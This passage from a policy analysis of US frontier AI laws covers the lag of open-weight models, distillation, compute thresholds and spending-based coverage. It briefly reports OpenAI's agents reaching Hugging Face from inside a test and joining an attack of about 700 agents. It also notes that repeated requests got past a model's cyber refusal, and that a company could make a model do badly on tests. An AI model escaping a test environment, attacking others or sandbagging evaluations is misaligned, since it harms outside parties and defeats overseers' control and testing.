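The opposite complaint is that a narrow law misses too much. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but consider them badly incomplete, because AI also depends on data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. Their concern is mostly with harms outside the definition of catastrophic risk. But even for harms within that definition, a law covering only the leading developers has a problem, because others will soon be able to do what the leaders can do this year.

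The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how soon. Epoch, which combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

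AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, though it considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, from October, which puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

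The table applies these lags to an ability that first appears in a closed model released on 1 January.

| Measure | Lag | Open-weight models catch up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 months | 1 May | Epoch AI |
| General ability, if public tests understate the lag by half | About 8 months | 1 September | Calculated from Epoch AI and *How far behind are open models* |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 1 May to 1 August | AISI |
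| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 August | Epoch AI |

A law that covers only the leading developers would thus cover every model with a new ability for roughly four to eight months after the first one is released. Duties under the FRONTIER Act begin before release, so if a company first used the model internally for two months, this period would be two months longer. That is still a short time for a regulator. The independent organizations that assess very large developers would report every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A new ability could appear just after one report and be available for anyone to download before the next.

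A lag of months is still useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Defenders would learn what to prepare for from the leading developers' incident reports and test results. They need this warning because open-weight models are already useful to attackers. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a cyber task, but that repeating the request a few times got around the refusal.

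How long others take to copy a leading model matters less when the danger comes from the developer's own use of it. For example, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. Such accidents are likely to happen first at the leading companies, so a rule on how those companies monitor their agents would apply there to each new generation of models.

Congress would have to lower the compute threshold a long way to cover the followers. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all Chinese open-weight models, took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, around a twentieth of 10^26. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, the ideal cost of renting chips for a run that size is only about $2 million to $5 million. A threshold low enough to include these models would also include many start-ups and some university projects. The European Union has lower thresholds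 and, as CSIS explains, can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. This lets officials regulate a dangerous model without covering every model its size, but they have to recognise the danger first.

### Distillation

One way for followers to catch up is distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. The leader may have run millions of failed attempts during reinforcement learning before its model found a good way to solve a certain kind of problem, while the follower gets the worked solution for the price of a request. At an illustrative price of $15 per million fragments, a million answers of 2,000 fragments each would cost $30,000.

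However, a developer copying a stronger model can learn only from the outputs it can obtain. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it well behind the leading American models at attacking software, although ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If closed models refuse to write attack code for ordinary customers, developers copying them have few examples to train on. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, good safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills, and a law that binds only the leading developers has some effect on those who copy them.

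The FRONTIER Act makes little use of this. The duty to report stolen weights would probably not apply, because a customer who buys millions of answers never gets access to the weights. The leader's training compute would not count toward the follower's total either, since the count appears to start from zero for a new model trained on another model's answers.

### A rich laboratory with almost no revenue

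A company can train a powerful model for years without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was last reported to be worth $32 billion, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and had a website of about 320 words. The June draft of the federal bill would not have covered such a company, a gap the Canary analysis called the "Ilya loophole". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue.

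The July bill only partly closes the gap for developers that spend heavily but earn little. The lowest tier now has no revenue test, but both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned nothing would not have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor or register. It would have to publish a report only when it deployed a model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the commerce secretary could suspend its work in an emergency, but officials might know very little about the laboratory until an incident or emergency occurred.

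California's law has a similar gap, because its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts too, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors. A laboratory might therefore qualify if a big technology company backs it, but might not if its money comes from many separate funds. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes placing a developer in the federal bill's top tier if either its revenue or its spending is high enough. This would fix the problem with little burden on small companies, since they don't spend $10 billion in three years.

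### Foreign developers and downloadable weights

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce, regardless of nationality, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy. If a company in Beijing trained an open-weight model with more than 10^26 operations and let Americans download it, the bill would appear to require it to file the same reports as an American developer.

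Making the developer comply would be difficult. A penalty of $1 million a day means little to a company with no American staff, customers or bank accounts, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already downloaded. American companies also host Chinese models for customers. Epoch's tests, for example, include versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 that ran on the American services Fireworks and Together. The US could collect fines from these hosts, but the bill regulates companies that train frontier models, not those that only run someone else's.

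Congress could extend the duties to hosts, but this would hurt people who use open models for good purposes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt much faster than an organisation such as a hospital can. Restrictions on hosts would also not affect people who run the models on their own machines.

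Testing is easier because anyone can download an open-weight model, so the government does not need the developer's permission to examine it. The White House's voluntary arrangement reportedly excludes open models, but CAISI has still assessed one, GLM-5.2. It judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight system for cyber work at its release, though well below the strongest closed American models. Regular tests like this would give defenders some warning about models whose developers American law cannot easily reach, but could not make those developers add safeguards.

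## How does a compute threshold work, and how well does it find the dangerous models?

Officials can test an open-weight model once its weights are public, but a frontier law also has to cover closed models, preferably while they are still in training. It therefore needs a way to identify the models that matter before anyone has tested them. Most American frontier rules use training compute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

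### How engineers estimate training compute

The standard estimate, six operations for each parameter and fragment of text, can be written more exactly as:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are fragments of text, usually words or parts of words. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process any single token. Many recent models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so a model with two trillion total parameters might have 500 billion active ones, and only those add to the compute used on that token.

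The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, but it is usually close enough.

For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the original training run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is 10% short of the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model only if the law counts reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

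Engineers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so engineers also have to multiply by the fraction of that speed the chips achieve.

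The two methods can give different totals for the same run. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating everything adds about two operations per parameter for each token, so the chips perform eight operations where the formula assumes six. The original run in the example would then come to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold before any reinforcement learning. A statute that refers only to the computing power "used" in training could mean either figure.

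### Which operations count?

The main texts differ on how much of a model's later training to include.

| Text | Training that counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Computing power used to train the model, with no list of stages | Heim and Koessler |
| EU AI Act, Recital 111 | Activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Heim and Koessler |
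| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Heim and Koessler's own proposal (2024) | Pre-training only | Heim and Koessler |

Pre-training is the long initial training run on a broad body of text. California's SB 53 also counts the compute used in later training, and its wording is nearly the same as the federal bill's.

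A law that names reinforcement learning can still leave unclear whether all of its computing counts toward the threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and software then adjusts the parameters using some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer in the example learns from only a quarter of the tokens its model generates, more than half of the 2 × 10^25 operations go into generating them. A developer that counted only the learning would report a total of 9.9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. The federal bill counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both steps, but a sentence in a regulation would remove the doubt.

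Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is a larger gap. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate it, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it, so a developer could distil its own largest model into a smaller one and count only the compute used to train the smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. If it should, almost any model trained on a frontier model's output would be over the threshold.

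The bill is also unclear about companies that modify somebody else's model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But if a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original run took 2 × 10^26 operations, the total for the new model is still more than 10^26. On a literal reading, the start-up may have become a frontier developer after only a few days of computing. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this. They could exclude companies that add only a small fraction of the original compute, as long as the change doesn't make the model much more dangerous.

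### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold into American policy in October 2023. Companies that trained models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

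The threshold remained in use after the order ended. The Biden administration used it again in January 2025 for an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). State legislators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act later adopted it.

Nobody seems to have explained why the threshold should be 10^26. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found no justification for the number in any of the policies that used it. The threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, and Hooker wrote in July 2024 that no deployed model had reached it. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 and several of its rivals.

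*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international treaties, four of which specify compute limits. The level above which those four would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The proposals have a stricter purpose than Congress does, but a range this wide suggests that nobody knows the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

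### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds while the order was in force. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A model with lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

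The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and can calculate its compute before it starts, so the law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Lawmakers don't have to agree on a test for bioweapons skill before deciding whom to regulate. The cost of a run rises in proportion to its compute, so a threshold can exempt small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, under optimistic assumptions about chip rental. A threshold is also harder to evade than a particular test, because a company could make a model do badly on the test without making it much less useful, but cutting compute usually produces a worse model.

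For these reasons they wanted compute to serve as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including tests of its capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Regulators already use such filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it starts a full ecological assessment, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view and advises against letting compute directly decide high-stakes questions.

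Hooker thought compute too poor a guide even for this. She led the research lab at Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presented her argument to policymakers. She said better data and training methods were letting small models beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Researchers had also often failed to predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so any threshold was a guess. Existing rules did not specify how to count operations, so developers could manipulate the count. She also thought the government's few experts would spend their time on hypothetical future models while models already in use did harm.

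Hooker's comparison of Llama and Falcon is less dramatic when measured in compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama was trained on about 15 trillion. By the standard formula, training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon used only about five times the compute. Still, Llama did better with a fifth of the compute, which is good evidence for her view.

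Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's criticism lacked nuance about what a threshold was for, though their proposals overlapped. Hooker wanted to replace the fixed threshold with one that moved automatically with each year's models, and to combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures, but they opposed making the first selection with measures that are hard to obtain early, such as test results.

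Calling compute a first filter answers only half of Hooker's objection. Including some harmless models does little harm. For example, three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 were video generators, whose developers might have had to file some unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the tests that would reveal the danger apply only to models above the threshold. How well compute works as a filter therefore depends on how often leading models fall below the threshold.

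### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The best evidence on this is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

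OpenAI managed this by doing more post-training, the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow pre-training. Until 2024, most developers of language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason step by step. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same overall performance. Epoch warns that this tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

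Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to the same analysis, so GPT-5 was not unusual. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which puts most of these models below about 6 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, most of the best models in the world up to September 2025 were under the American threshold.

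The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models. If GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10^25, as one speculative estimate has it, OpenAI's framework would have to cover GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. OpenAI could include GPT-5 voluntarily, but the bill is meant to avoid relying on voluntary action.

Epoch expected the anomaly to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning-focused post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it in eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger total compute budget. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

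Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pre-training compute: existing research related performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more, and measuring every small update would be a nuisance. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute would, but expected regulators to allow for this when they chose the threshold. Reinforcement learning can now use a substantial share of training compute, so their second reason no longer holds, and Congress is right to count reinforcement learning too.

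### Compute spent after training

Compute thresholds do not count the computing power used for inference, which means running a finished model. More inference can make a model considerably more capable, because a user can let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference could make a model below the threshold as capable as models above it.

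A threshold would capture little of this even if it counted inference. By the standard estimate, a model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to generate a token, so a 2,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^15. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at the same question would use 2 × 10^19 operations, one five-millionth of a 10^26 threshold.

Inference cannot fully replace training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites one case in which performance kept improving as inference compute rose 10,000-fold, but calls it doubtful that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of a 100,000-fold increase. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises the serious but unmeasured possibility that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass could need only 10^24 in one that relies on heavy inference.

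None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes duties on inference. If inference counted toward the threshold, the same model would be above it for a customer who spends heavily and below it for one who asks a quick question, and a developer cannot know before release which customers it will have. It makes more sense to leave inference out of the threshold and require testers to use plenty of it, because a safety test that gives a model one short attempt at each task can badly underestimate what a patient attacker would get from it.

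Developers' compute budgets have also shifted toward inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The final training run, which a threshold measures, uses a modest share of a frontier developer's compute.

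### How many models are above the line?

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning knew of two publicly available models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 30 trained with more than 10^25. To forecast the number of such models, they projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

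| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached similar numbers. Its main scenario has about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and its other scenarios range from 10 to 80. Both forecasts rely on the same database and on trends that mostly predate the shift to reasoning models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

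The forecast for 10^25 has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above that line and another 22 that might have been above it, so the true number was probably between 33 and 55. The forecast for 10^26 is harder to judge. Only Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 were above that line on the list. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and GPT-4.5 may belong there too. Three or four models would be at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. No comparable public count exists for late 2026, so the prediction of 24 remains untested.

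A few companies may train most of these models, but more models still mean more reports to read. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' secret training runs. The threshold could also exclude a model that can help make a bioweapon just because another developer had trained a much larger one.

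### The effect of better algorithms

Even if a threshold is right when Congress adopts it, improvements in training methods will change which models it captures. The table shows the compute needed in later years for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, if that amount is divided by the same factor every year.

| Years later | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 6 times a year |
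|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, a developer could reproduce the capability with a ninth of the compute at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster one, and stay well under the American threshold. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, the run's ideal chip cost would fall from $55–85 million to $6–9 million at the slower rate, or to about $2 million at the faster one. Chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would halve these reduced costs.

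The rates of three and six are illustrations, and the true rate is uncertain. To measure it, researchers have to compare models that differ in data, size and training method, usually without full information about any of them. Progress also comes in jumps. The reasoning methods of 2024 produced perhaps a tenfold saving at once, and there may not be another like it. The rate also depends heavily on which ability is measured. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, a different but related quantity, has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Small differences in the rate compound, so the two columns of the table differ by a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

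As training becomes more efficient, the threshold could reasonably move down or up, depending on what Congress wants it to catch. If Congress is worried about a particular ability, such as help with a bioweapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that ability. If it wants to watch the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise, or it will cover more and more ordinary companies. Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider algorithmic efficiency when they review the threshold, but only lets them raise it. They could not lower it if a dangerous ability came to need less compute, which is the strongest reason to consider efficiency.

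### Who checks the count?

A developer would first decide for itself whether it had passed 10^26, since it knows its own training compute better than anyone else. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model includes no method for measuring compute, and the bill doesn't require officials to set one by regulation. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that the industry had no standard method, although the Frontier Model Forum had issued guidance. They thought the details mattered little when the largest runs were growing fourfold every year, since a developer near the threshold would soon be far over it. The details matter more when leading models stay close to the threshold for years, as they did between 2023 and 2025.

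Cloud companies could provide an independent check. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use chips that their parent companies own, so no outside provider has these records.

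Rental records also don't show what the chips were used for. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so the whole fleet could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 16 hours, and do so more than 500 times in a year. An inspector who knew only the size of the fleet could not tell whether those operations trained one large model, ran thousands of experiments or answered customers' questions. To find out, the inspector would need the developer's logs of individual training runs.

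A company could try to stay below the threshold by describing part of a run as an experiment, or by training several specialised models separately and combining them. *Beyond Training* cites researchers who say a developer can also reuse components of existing models or expand a smaller model into a larger one. The FRONTIER Act rules out only the simplest method, moving work into later stages. Whether the others would work depends on how officials interpret "original training run".

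Splitting a run among data centres could also defeat checks on customers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made data centres verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that such rules themselves rely on compute thresholds. A customer that rented a fifth of the chips it needed from each of five companies might not trigger the check at any of them.

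Researchers outside the industry can do little to catch mistakes. They estimate compute from a model's parameters and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, but developers of closed models seldom publish either. Epoch AI has sometimes estimated compute from test scores instead, by looking at how much compute other models needed to score as well. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

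Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the extra computing these models do while answering changes the relationship between training compute and performance. Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so outsiders have no good way to estimate their training compute. In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and reported that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, somebody should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the summer of 2026. Either growth has slowed or a developer has trained a much larger model without disclosing its size.

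An auditor with access to the logs could settle such questions, but the FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only for large frontier developers, which have already accepted that they trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations. Those audits examine whether the developers follow their safety frameworks. If a company put its largest model at 9.9 × 10^25, the Act would not require an auditor to check that figure.

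## Should coverage depend on money or on capability instead?

A compute threshold can miss a company that spends billions of dollars on AI if its largest model falls just short of 10^26 operations. Congress could avoid this with an entity-based rule, which covers a company for characteristics such as its size or spending, regardless of the model in question. It could also use a capability-based rule, which sets duties according to what tests show a model can do. The American frontier laws use compute to decide which developers to cover and money to decide which of them have heavier duties.

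### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the danger comes from everything a developer does, and that a law aimed at individual models will miss much of it. Suppose a developer discovers a much cheaper way to train powerful models but guards the method badly, and a foreign government steals it. That government can then build dangerous models without taking any of the developer's own. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report stolen weights, but the bill's list of critical safety incidents doesn't include stolen training methods. A rule about models also does little about a company whose careless vetting lets an employee sabotage its security systems.

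Models can be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Testing either one alone might reveal little danger. Dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them is near 10^26 operations. About 700 agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, so the number of agents a company runs, and what it lets them access, can matter as much as the underlying model.

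A developer's own use of a model creates further risks. If a model has unintended goals and the company uses it to train later models or watch for intruders, that one fault can spread to systems that nobody thought to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise many financial firms as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation mostly covers individual products, since what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. An AI model in wide use is closer to a bank's product because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for new ways around its safeguards.

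Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and change the software around them, so a law that requires a report for each new model needs a rule about which changes matter. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write that rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to report regularly on any major new capability in whatever it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

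They also reject regulating mainly the businesses that use AI. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. A business that rents a model can also do little about a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

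They offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It includes no compute threshold. They expect a spending test to need updating less often than a technical one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and because legislators understand budgets better than training methods.

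A legislature can decide which companies a law covers separately from what the law requires of them. For example, it could require any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to control the risks of all its activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would capture many of the benefits of an entity-based rule, though it would keep the weaknesses of the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. It requires a large developer's safety framework to address internal governance and decisions about internal use, but only for models above the threshold.

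### Objections to entity-based rules

A company might avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each just below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that a sham restructuring would be easy to spot. This seems right for American companies, because officials can demand their accounts, but it is less convincing for a foreign developer with no American office.

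The more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. If many cheap models could help someone make a bioweapon, they think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but not sufficient. They would also want heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislature also said, in a finding attached to SB 53, that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

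A company's spending will become a poorer guide to the danger it poses, just as compute has, if reinforcement learning on a smaller budget produces equally capable models. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could focus on large companies because pre-training needed resources officials could track and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. He sees increasing evidence that this period is ending.

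Entity-based rules can also cover companies that pose little danger. A company might spend $2 billion on AI research and produce only mediocre models. Covering it would waste some of its money and some of the regulator's time, but it could clearly afford a safety plan. Missing a dangerous developer would be much worse, so it is reasonable to cover a few large, harmless companies in exchange for a rule that is hard to evade.

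Evidence on cyber skills so far shows the best-funded closed developers in the lead, with cheaper open-weight models several months behind. This supports using a financial threshold to decide which companies to watch most closely, but it does not show that companies below the threshold are safe.

### The money tests in American law

California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The wording is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges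 and universities.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law based coverage on how much a developer had spent on computing. The state switched to California's revenue test when it amended the law. The June draft of the federal bill also set its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that this would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. The July bill has lower revenue limits for its "large" tier but adds a spending test.

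| Text | Money test | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | At least $100 million in computing costs to train the model | One model's training | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| New York RAISE Act, original | More than $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model, and more than $100 million in total | One model; total | Cooley |
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year | AGORA |
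| New York RAISE Act, amended | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year | Illinois General Assembly |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Revenue of $500 million or more | One year | Hendrix |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months | U.S. House of Representatives |
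| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months | U.S. House of Representatives |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of what the states require. The Act also applies its test on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could become a large developer within weeks of passing both limits. In California, a company whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

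The longer period also keeps companies covered after a bad year. If a developer's revenue fell from $600 million in 2026 to $400 million in 2027, it would lose its "large" status in California at the start of 2028. The federal bill would still count its revenue from both years.

The federal bill's definition of an affiliate mentions control only "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly. Such a parent could argue that its own revenue doesn't count toward the laboratory's total. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by copying California's definition, which covers both direct and indirect control.

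### Four invented companies

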